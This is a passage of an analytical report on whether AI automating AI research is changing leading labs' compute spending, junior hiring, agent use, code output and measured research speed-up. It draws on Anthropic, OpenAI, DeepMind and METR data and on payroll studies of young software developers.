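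The staff data have problems too. The headcounts include everyone a lab employs, so if labs hired salespeople faster than researchers, compute per researcher grew faster than the data show. Reliable pay data exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other labs and years, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, pay sites and news reports, and assumed that salary was always 40 per cent of total pay. That is a reasonable guess for a recent year, since everything except shares made up about 35 per cent of Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026. But if shares used to be a smaller part of pay, total pay rose faster than the data show, and the true elasticity of substitution between compute and staff is lower than 2.58. The paper also reports 27 observations, but the years it lists for the four labs add up to 25.

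Better data would not fully solve the problem, because AI did little research before 2025. The estimates measure how well chips used for experiments replace people. For hiring, it matters more how well AI systems doing research on those chips would replace people, and the estimates do not show this.

### An earlier estimate from computer vision

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) calculates how much compute and researchers' skill each contributed to progress on two computer vision tasks. It covers 151 deep-learning models (the type of AI behind today's language models) published between 2012 and 2021. The paper uses data on each model's compute and performance, and estimates the researchers' skill from their publication records.

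By one estimate, a company doing deep-learning research in a competitive market would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research. Equipment and software made up about 6 per cent of university spending in those fields in 2020, so five times that share would be around 30 per cent. At MiniMax and Z.ai, research and development compute made up more than 70 per cent of combined spending on that compute and staff.

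The gap between 30 and 70 per cent does not show that compute has been replacing people, because language models take far more compute to train than the vision models of the 2010s did, and the two companies' figures include final training runs. The main calculation by Besiroglu and colleagues also assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. At that value, cheaper chips never change the compute share, so the calculation estimates how much compute matters but not how easily it replaces researchers. They report that their results hold with other elasticities.

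### Larger experiments without automation

The compute share of research spending can rise steeply even if AI does no research. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who cost $1 million each, and each runs one large experiment a year that also costs $1 million. Compute is then half of the lab's research spending. If its best models come to use ten times as much compute, its experiments grow in proportion, and the price of compute halves, each experiment will cost $5 million. The compute share rises to 83 per cent, although the lab still has 100 researchers running 100 experiments a year.

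Compute was growing quickly long before AI could write useful code. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute in landmark AI models had doubled about every six months since deep learning took off, or fourfold a year. Anthropic's compute spending has also been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Growth in compute isn't directly comparable to growth in spending, but the earlier trend shows that growth this fast is possible without automated research.

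Labs also commit to compute years ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. That equals 20 years of spending at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, so the company presumably expects to spend much faster. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as presenting recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, as the core of the business plan. If so, some of the growth in compute spending reflects automation that Anthropic expects but may not achieve.

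Even in a takeoff, a leading lab might use only a small share of its compute to run automated researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a share of 5 to 10 per cent, with 35 per cent going to the researchers' experiments and 20 per cent to producing synthetic training data. An outsider who saw only the lab's total compute spending could therefore easily miss the part that replaces people.

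### What researchers' own AI use costs

A more direct measure is how much AI a lab's own staff use. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at the list prices customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year. Typical pay at leading labs is about $1 million by Epoch AI's estimate, so the AI would cost 60 per cent as much as the person using it. Few other employers spend nearly as much. According to figures from Jellyfish, a software analytics company, cited by R&D World, early adopters of Anthropic's coding agent spend $252 a month per developer. OpenAI's median researcher uses about 200 times as much.

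A lab can run its own models for less than the list price. In 2025 the compute for serving customers cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue, according to the figures Epoch AI used. At that rate, $600,000 of AI use at list prices would cost the lab $360,000. But if the lab is so short of chips that it has to turn customers away, each dollar of internal use displaces a dollar of sales, and the true cost is closer to the list price.

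The comparison is rough in other ways. Agents can work at weekends, and 365 days of use would cost $876,000. The heaviest users may use many times the median. Compute for the experiments that agents start is probably an additional cost. Spending on AI also does not measure how much useful work the AI does, since an agent that fails ten times before succeeding costs more than one that succeeds on the first try.

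Anthropic's filing contains a similar measure for the whole company. In April 2026, the value of its employees' use of Claude, its own AI model, exceeded its staff costs for the month for the first time. The comparison again uses list prices and excludes shares. The value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Neely's *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* (2026). Neely points out that a company can cut this kind of spending in an afternoon, but not wages.

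These figures also suggest that list prices can be far above costs. If the 250-fold growth over eight months was steady, use doubled every month, and September's use would have been worth more than 30 times as much at list prices as staff had cost in April. If staff cost $150 million in April, excluding shares, September's use would have been worth about $4.7 billion, but Anthropic was spending only about $3.3 billion a month on compute for all purposes. Either most of the growth came before April, or the use cost the company far less than its list price.

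Still, a 250-fold increase is much larger than the growth in Anthropic's revenue over the same months. Chan and colleagues suggested that a lab is probably automating more of its work if its own agents' compute use grows faster than its customers'. Anthropic seems to meet that test, but the 250-fold increase includes use by sales and legal staff as well as researchers, and it started from a very low level.

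Heavy use of AI does not mean that a lab wants fewer researchers. Spending on AI can grow quickly even if AI complements researchers, because AI becomes more useful each time it learns a new task. AI of a given ability has become cheaper while labs' spending on it has risen relative to pay. Under the share formula, this would normally suggest that AI and researchers are substitutes, but that inference requires c to stay the same, and c changes as AI learns new tasks. If AI had not been free in the ten-task example, a lab would have spent more on it per researcher with each task it learned, and researchers' pay would also have risen until AI learned the last task.

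## Staff numbers and seniority inside the labs

In 2026 Anthropic's use of its own AI grew much faster than its staff, but its staff grew quickly too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI still seem to be adding people, which a lab would presumably stop doing if it had no more use for them. However, Anthropic has become much less interested in hiring beginners.

### Headcounts since 2023

| Lab | Date | Employees |
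|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Start of 2023 | 375 |
| OpenAI | End of 2023 | 770 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 (planned) | About 8,000 |
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Anthropic | End of 2023 | 300 |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | About 5,300 |

The 2023 figures come from Pasricha's article, and Anthropic's latest figure comes from its accounts. OpenAI's 2026 figures are less certain. Tetley (2026) takes them from a Financial Times report that cited two unnamed people. Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify them.

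Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in 2023 and has averaged about 2.8-fold a year since then, so headcounts go out of date quickly. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees. A company that triples every year grows from 3,500 to 5,300 people in four and a half months, so that figure may have been correct in the spring.

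In January 2026 Sam Altman reportedly said that OpenAI would hire more slowly. Two months later, the plan to reach 8,000 people emerged, which required about 12 new employees a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. OpenAI's staff had doubled in 2023 and then grown about 2.2-fold a year until March 2026. The plan implied only slightly slower growth, of about 2.1-fold a year. However, the plan shows only what OpenAI intended in March, not how many people it had hired by December.

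Altman's remark could be consistent with the plan if OpenAI meant to slow hiring only in some departments. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the plan to OpenAI's effort to sell more to businesses after losing business customers to Anthropic. If, for example, 1,500 of the 4,500 employees were researchers and only 300 of the 3,500 recruits joined them, OpenAI's total staff would grow by 78 per cent but its research staff by only 20 per cent. The plan included research jobs, but the reported totals do not include a separate figure for them.

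Research staff are even harder to count at the other two large American labs. Alphabet does not report Google DeepMind's staff separately, and the LinkedIn-based estimate for Meta shows almost no change in the number of research scientists in the year to August 2026. Meta has also moved existing employees into AI roles, which could make its AI staff appear to grow without new hires.

### Anthropic's junior staff

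Anthropic has published far more about who it hires than the other labs have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 16 October 2026) is based on the company's employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars, interviewers' assessments of recruits, and interviews with 17 employees.

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the share of juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent among new technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent among all technical staff. By mid-2026, only 6 per cent of technical vacancies were for juniors, which suggests that their share of hires could fall further.

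These are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year. Technical staff grew slightly less than the rest, from 61 to 56 per cent of all employees, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), so their number rose about 2.75-fold. For every 100 technical employees at the start, the change looks like this:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Junior technical staff | 21 | 39 |
| Other technical staff | 79 | 236 |
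| All technical staff | 100 | 275 |

The number of juniors therefore almost doubled, even though their share fell by a third. The true increase may be larger, because the fall in share was measured over about 15 months and the tripling in headcount over only 12.

The number of juniors Anthropic hired each month may have hardly changed. If technical hiring grew as fast as technical staff, Anthropic later hired 275 people a month for every 100 it hired a month in early 2025. Those hires would have included 25 juniors, down from 27, and 250 more experienced people, up from 73. Technical hiring kept growing, but if it grew less than threefold, the number of juniors hired each month fell.

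Juniors' share of hires is better evidence of what Anthropic wants than their share of staff, because promotions also reduce the number of juniors. If juniors made up 18 per cent of the 175 people added in the table (halfway between the first and last shares of hires), Anthropic would have added about 31 juniors and ended up with 52, not 39. The other 13 would have been promoted or left.

Juniors made up 26 per cent of non-technical hires and 25 per cent of non-technical staff in mid-2026, with no large change since early 2025. A growing company might prefer experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. It may need more managers, or its valuable stock may attract people who would once have turned it down. If such reasons applied across the whole company, the proportion of juniors in non-technical jobs should have fallen too. Within the company, the number of junior staff also grew more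 slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work.

Anthropic most likely changed the kind of technical person it hired while it was growing very fast, and AI was probably a large part of the reason. This matches what the ten-task example predicts when AI takes over junior tasks first, except that junior hiring has not stopped. The example also predicts higher pay for seniors, but the study's main findings don't cover pay, and Anthropic's accounts give only a company-wide staff cost.

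### Why managers wanted fewer juniors

Job advertisements for juniors fell most sharply after December 2025. In January 2026, the technical teams that used Claude most began to discuss needing fewer juniors, because they could leave more coding and debugging to Claude. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. The advertisements therefore changed months before many of the effects could appear in staff numbers.

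One employee singled out performance engineers, who make software run faster, and said AI's help with their work "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". That work requires a lot of expertise, so AI was taking over more than simple tasks. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on field-specific technical knowledge. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explained the preference for very experienced people by saying "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work.

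In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou 2026) describes the machine-learning managers as admitting to "reducing headcount", but a team can still grow when its manager hires less than planned. The survey suggests that AI reduced hiring somewhat below what it would otherwise have been, more often in machine learning than in ordinary software engineering.

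Non-technical employees also do some of the work that a junior engineer might once have done. Their use of Claude for coding rose from twice a month per person in August 2025 to 90 times a month in May 2026. One salesperson spent three or four hours building a business dashboard that would have taken engineers several days. Autor and Thompson's theory similarly predicts that more people can do a job once a machine takes over the expert part. At Anthropic, those people were already employees, so the change did not show up as extra hiring of less specialised engineers.

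Managers may also be reacting to what they expect AI to do later. In a separate survey of 1,334 Anthropic employees, more than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their work by 2030.

### Counting agents' hours

In March 2026, Anthropic's AI agents worked more hours in total than its employees for the first time. By August, counting only agents that employees directed themselves, agents were working six hours for every human hour across the company and 19 in the research organisation. At 19 to 1, a researcher who works 40 hours a week would direct 760 agent hours, equivalent to between four and five agents running day and night.

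An agent hour is not equivalent to an hour of human work, because the count includes the time of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. If an agent splits a one-hour job among ten subagents that each run for an hour, the count rises by at least ten hours, even if nine of the subagents find nothing useful. Human hours are the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week, so any overtime makes the ratio of agent hours to human hours too high.

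The count of agent hours excludes waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones. Agents spend about 80 per cent of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. In the extreme case, if waiting also made up 80 per cent of the counted hours, six agent hours would contain only 1.2 hours of activity. The growth in agent hours is better evidence than the ratio itself because the counting method is the same each month.

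The ratio is also a weak measure of the share of research that AI has taken over. In the ten-task example, one essential task was enough to keep researchers in demand, however many hours AI spent on the other nine.

### Engineers with and without agents

Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) in mid-2026 as in December 2025. Part of the increase could have come from new projects or a change in working habits, so Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had started using coding agents with 74 who had not. They counted an engineer as having started in the first month with at least five agent sessions.

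The comparison adjusts for permanent differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. If an adopter goes from 20 commits a month to 50 while non-adopters go from 20 to 30, the estimated effect of the agents is 20 commits a month, because the adopter would probably have made the other ten extra commits anyway. In the real data, output rose quickly after adoption, and the increase was statistically significant.

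The extra code could be of lower quality, so the researchers compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People deleted or reversed both kinds at about the same rate within 90 days. But engineers presumably checked much of the agents' code before saving it, so this result applies to supervised agents. Ninety days may also be too short for some design mistakes to cause problems.

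The comparison's main limitation, according to the study, is that adoption was not random. Engineers might start using agents when they move to a project that needs a lot of new code, and would have written more that month anyway. Adjusting for permanent differences in ability does not fix this. The 74 non-adopters may also be unusual, since one employee described constant pressure at Anthropic to "use Claude for everything".

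Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not settle how hiring changes, because higher productivity can lead a company to hire more engineers or fewer. Anthropic's technical staff almost tripled while output per engineer rose, so the productivity effect seems to have been larger than the displacement effect for technical staff as a whole. Rapid sales growth probably helped by giving the company more work and the money to pay for it.

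### Human attention as the bottleneck

The study concludes that human attention now limits what Anthropic's agents can produce. It estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results for several departments:

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output |
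|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

This text comes to more than six million words, too much to read in a week, so engineers and researchers have to ignore most of it and decide which agents to answer first. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

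Employees have responded by doing more "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them and setting one agent to review another. This work rose from 10 per cent of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. The median employee also spends 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown. The increase was 16 per cent among technical staff who do not manage anyone.

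If human attention is the bottleneck, another person who can direct agents well is valuable, which helps explain why Anthropic kept hiring experienced staff. A beginner who needs supervision uses up some of that attention. Suppose a senior engineer can supervise ten agents, and a new graduate takes as much of the engineer's time as four of them. Hiring the graduate raises current output only if they contribute more than those four agents would, directly or by supervising agents of their own.

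The 80 per cent waiting time does not measure how much Anthropic would gain from more people. An agent waiting for an answer uses little computing power, so leaving it idle wastes almost nothing. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If many agents do low-value work, answering them faster would add little.

The bottleneck may also be temporary. An agent that sorts other agents' requests already saves some human attention, and better models might need fewer answers from people. Anthropic could then need fewer experienced staff as well.

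Some employees whose tasks AI takes over move elsewhere in the company. A design team that wrote short texts for Claude's website began using AI to write them in spring 2026, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50 per cent more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. An outsider who looked only for dismissals would miss these moves, which fill posts that could otherwise have gone to new recruits.

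### Critics and motives

Anthropic published the study ten days before it publicly filed to sell shares. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that it was written from the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and pointed out that no outside auditors had assessed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's article, adds that some AI researchers saw the study as an attempt to raise the company's valuation.

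Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build better AI, so evidence that agents already do much of the company's work supports its case to investors. Anthropic also sells the agents that the study describes, and it released only totals and charts, so outsiders cannot recalculate the results. The motive to impress investors casts more doubt on some findings than on others. Anthropic could have chosen a flattering definition of an agent hour from many possible ones. It had less freedom in counting how many of its recruits were junior, although it decided which job levels to call junior. The claim that AI caused the decline depends partly on what managers said, and managers at an AI company may be quick to credit AI.

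Another critic, Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University, suggested that companies elsewhere may be undoing their pandemic hiring, or blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. The first explanation cannot apply to Anthropic, which had only 85 employees at the start of 2023. A version of the second could apply if Anthropic would have switched to more experienced recruits even without AI. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to give AI some of the software work while hiring fewer beginners. Anthropic can avoid the consequences for a while by recruiting people trained by other companies, but those companies may be cutting back too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), by three of the same researchers, drew on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and found few layoffs but reduced hiring.

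The study acknowledges that Anthropic's measures to protect its staff, such as share ownership and early warnings about threatened jobs, do not help people the company never hires.

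## AI-written code and measured research speed-up

Anthropic may have cut back on junior hiring because AI had already taken over juniors' work, or because it expected AI to do so soon. Measurements of what AI does inside the labs could help distinguish these explanations. Companies most often publish the share of their code that AI writes, but the research speed-up from AI matters more for pay and hiring.

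### What counts as AI-written code

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026. Human developers then reviewed the code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI had written 20 to 30 per cent of the code in some projects. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* adds that Microsoft's chief technology officer expected AI to generate 95 per cent of code within five years. It also reports that Meta set certain groups a target of making 55 per cent of their code changes with an agent's help by the end of 2025.

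Anthropic's figure is higher. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its production codebase, according to Mentat's *The lab that wants a brake*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in early 2025. Engineers still direct the work and review the result.

These percentages are hard to compare because they count different things. If an agent renames something across 900 lines of code in one change, and a person makes nine changes of about 11 lines each, AI has written 90 per cent of the lines but made only 10 per cent of the changes. Counting characters can be even more misleading, because an autocomplete tool could supply most of the characters while the programmer decides what every line does.

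Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The 88 per cent figure is more relevant to hiring, because a lab needs staff for every change that an agent can't finish alone. OpenAI tracks lines changed, among other measures, but warns that the amount of code is easy to count and has an uncertain relationship to research progress.

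### Why 90 per cent of the code is not ten times the output

If AI writes 90 per cent of the code, the total amount of code would be ten times higher only if people still wrote as much by hand as before. They usually write much less, and coding is only part of the job.

Suppose a researcher works ten hours a day and spends three of them coding. The table shows how long the same work would take with AI.

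| | Coding, including directing and checking AI | Everything else | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 hours | 7 hours | 10 hours | 1 |
| AI saves 90% of coding time | 0.3 hours | 7 hours | 7.3 hours | 1.37 |
| The same, but directing and checking AI takes an hour | 1.3 hours | 7 hours | 8.3 hours | 1.20 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 0 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours | 1.43 |

If someone spends three of every ten working hours coding, the whole job would go only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast if coding took no time. The limit is higher for people who code more, such as the researchers Owen interviewed, and AI can also save time on the other seven hours.

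In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as before 2025. By the same arithmetic, the researcher in the example could produce at most 1.4 times as much code if every project needed a fixed amount of code and the other seven hours of work took as long as before. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be saving time on other work, writing wordier code, or writing code they would not have bothered with before.

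Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, 27 per cent of the work employees did with Claude consisted of tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building nice-to-have dashboards. A dashboard that would have taken three days to build by hand may be worth much less than three days of an engineer's time. Epoch AI therefore treats estimates based on code volume as an upper limit on the time AI saves.

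### Trials with developers

A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing how long similar tasks take with and without AI. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The data come from February to June 2025, when coding agents were much weaker than they are now. Tasks took about 20 per cent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time by 20 per cent.

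METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 per cent for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4 per cent for the 47 new ones. Both margins of error include a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI.

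This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. For example, if AI halves the time for five of ten equally long tasks and doesn't affect the other five, it saves 25 per cent of the time overall. But if developers withhold the five tasks that AI speeds up, because they would hate to do them by hand, the trial will show no saving. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so trials like these will probably become less informative as the question becomes more important.

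Surveys are easier to run but depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The workers estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Anthropic staff's estimates have risen much faster. In the earlier survey they reported a 50 per cent productivity gain. In a 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported about four times as much output as without AI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By autumn 2026 staff were informally reporting about twelvefold gains. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and wording, among other problems.

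The developers in the first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold and a twelvefold gain about eightfold. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, but it would have to be much larger to eliminate the gain.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. Before June, its agents had worked fewer hours than its people. Anthropic's research organisation reported 19 agent hours per human hour in the same month. The two labs may count agents' time differently, so their ratios can't show which lab has automated more.

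Some of OpenAI's other evidence shows people doing less technical support for researchers. Its researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one ended its office hours so it could work on other improvements. An outsider counting dismissals or vacancies would have missed this change.

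The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown too, so AI may not have caused the increase. Success rates are a more direct measure. An AI system reviewed the tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimated how long a person would have needed for each, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for tasks that agents finished without human help:

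| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Doubling an agent's success rate can far more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The agent then saves an average of 11 minutes per task at a 23 per cent success rate, and 53 minutes at 46 per cent. Below about 17 per cent, using the agent wastes time. A lab's need for junior staff could therefore change quickly even if its agents improve steadily, which may be why one Anthropic employee felt that hiring needs had changed "basically overnight".

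Real agents are less all-or-nothing than this, because researchers often correct them partway through a task. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. If they gave agents harder tasks in October than in March, the rates understate how much the agents improved.

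The averages hide large differences between types of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to customers. If Anthropic's agents have similar strengths, they could already do some of the work of its London team, which keeps the main training runs going. Engineers who write serving code would be harder to replace. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to its research, even though some of its researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day.

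### Different results at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's October report found no significant speed-up in the lab's own AI progress. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon, one of its newest models, scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to extra compute and investment in its organisation.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International, he called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. AI could have contributed to those gains without speeding up progress if other improvements were becoming harder to find. He may also have been describing newer models than the report did, or speaking more loosely.

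### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR had far better access to Anthropic than outsiders normally get. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

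The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The tests mostly have clear right answers, so progress on open-ended research could be slower.

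Including unreleased models noticeably changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before Anthropic added its latest internal models. With public models alone, an observer could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

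Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals.

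An earlier disclosure gives more reason for caution. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a large speed-up from AI that was not quite twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

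A lab may understate automation to stay below its own safety threshold. Anthropic, however, also had a reason to exaggerate it before selling shares. Each lab chooses its own measures, so even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. OpenAI has argued that the law should require labs to publish their progress towards automated research.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, which is that Anthropic may have benefited later from a training method that had already helped OpenAI. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length before answering. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If the same method explains it, Anthropic's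 faster progress would be weak evidence of automation. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but its reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause now are among the evidence Anthropic removed.

Research compute is another possible cause. METR ruled out training compute, but a lab can also make progress faster by running more experiments. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the rate of software progress is proportional to

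(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

For software progress to become three times as fast, research labour must become about 7.4 times as productive if research compute stays on its old trend, but only three times as productive if compute also triples relative to that trend. Tadepalli argues that a lab with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more compute, and estimates that AI's direct share of the acceleration is below half once this extra compute is included. However, AI would still be an indirect cause if the lab bought the compute because its researchers could use it.

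*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a much larger estimate of researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the removed evidence. Models improve through better software and more training compute, so doubling the overall rate of progress through software alone might require software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and research compute matter equally, research labour must then rise by the square of that, a factor of four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is a tenfold gain. This is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but both figures are very uncertain.

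### What a speed-up implies for pay

AI was probably not doing much of the research when the bidding war for researchers began. Meta made its enormous offers in the summer of 2025 and paused hiring that August, before the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic. In METR's first trial, which ended that June, AI was still slowing experienced developers down. Labs may, however, have been paying for the automation they expected. Automation is a more plausible explanation for the fall in Anthropic's advertisements for juniors, which was sharpest after December 2025, within months of the start of the acceleration.

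A measured speed-up can't show on its own whether researchers should become more expensive. If labour and research compute matter equally and compute is fixed, Cotra's tenfold gain in research labour means the lab does about 3.2 times as much research. METR would measure the same acceleration however AI supplied the extra labour. If AI makes each researcher ten times as productive, one more researcher also adds about 3.2 times as much as before. But if AI does the work of nine extra researchers for every human one, and does it equally well, one more person adds only about a third as much as before.

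Hiring data can help tell the two cases apart. Anthropic's rapid hiring of experienced people fits the first better, while the shrinking share of juniors among its recruits is closer to the second.

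## Payroll and résumé studies of entry-level software jobs

The falling share of juniors among Anthropic's recruits could be specific to one fast-growing AI company. Economists have looked for the same change at ordinary employers, where most software developers work. They have found that American companies are hiring fewer young people for jobs like software development, but they disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

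The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do or speed up. Software developers are in the most exposed group.

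Figures that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly show that between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. This left young employment in the exposed jobs 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. In October 2026, the lab reported that employment among software developers had fallen a lot for those aged 22 to 25 and modestly for the next-youngest groups, but had grown for older ones.

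### Comparing jobs within a company

Young developers might be losing jobs simply because their employers are doing badly. Comparing different jobs at the same company helps to test this. Suppose a company has 100 young developers and 100 young warehouse workers, and a year later it has 72 and 90. Poor sales may explain the 10 per cent fall in young warehouse workers, but the number of young developers has fallen a further 20 per cent relative to them. If the company still has as many older developers as before, a general cutback in software work doesn't explain the difference either.

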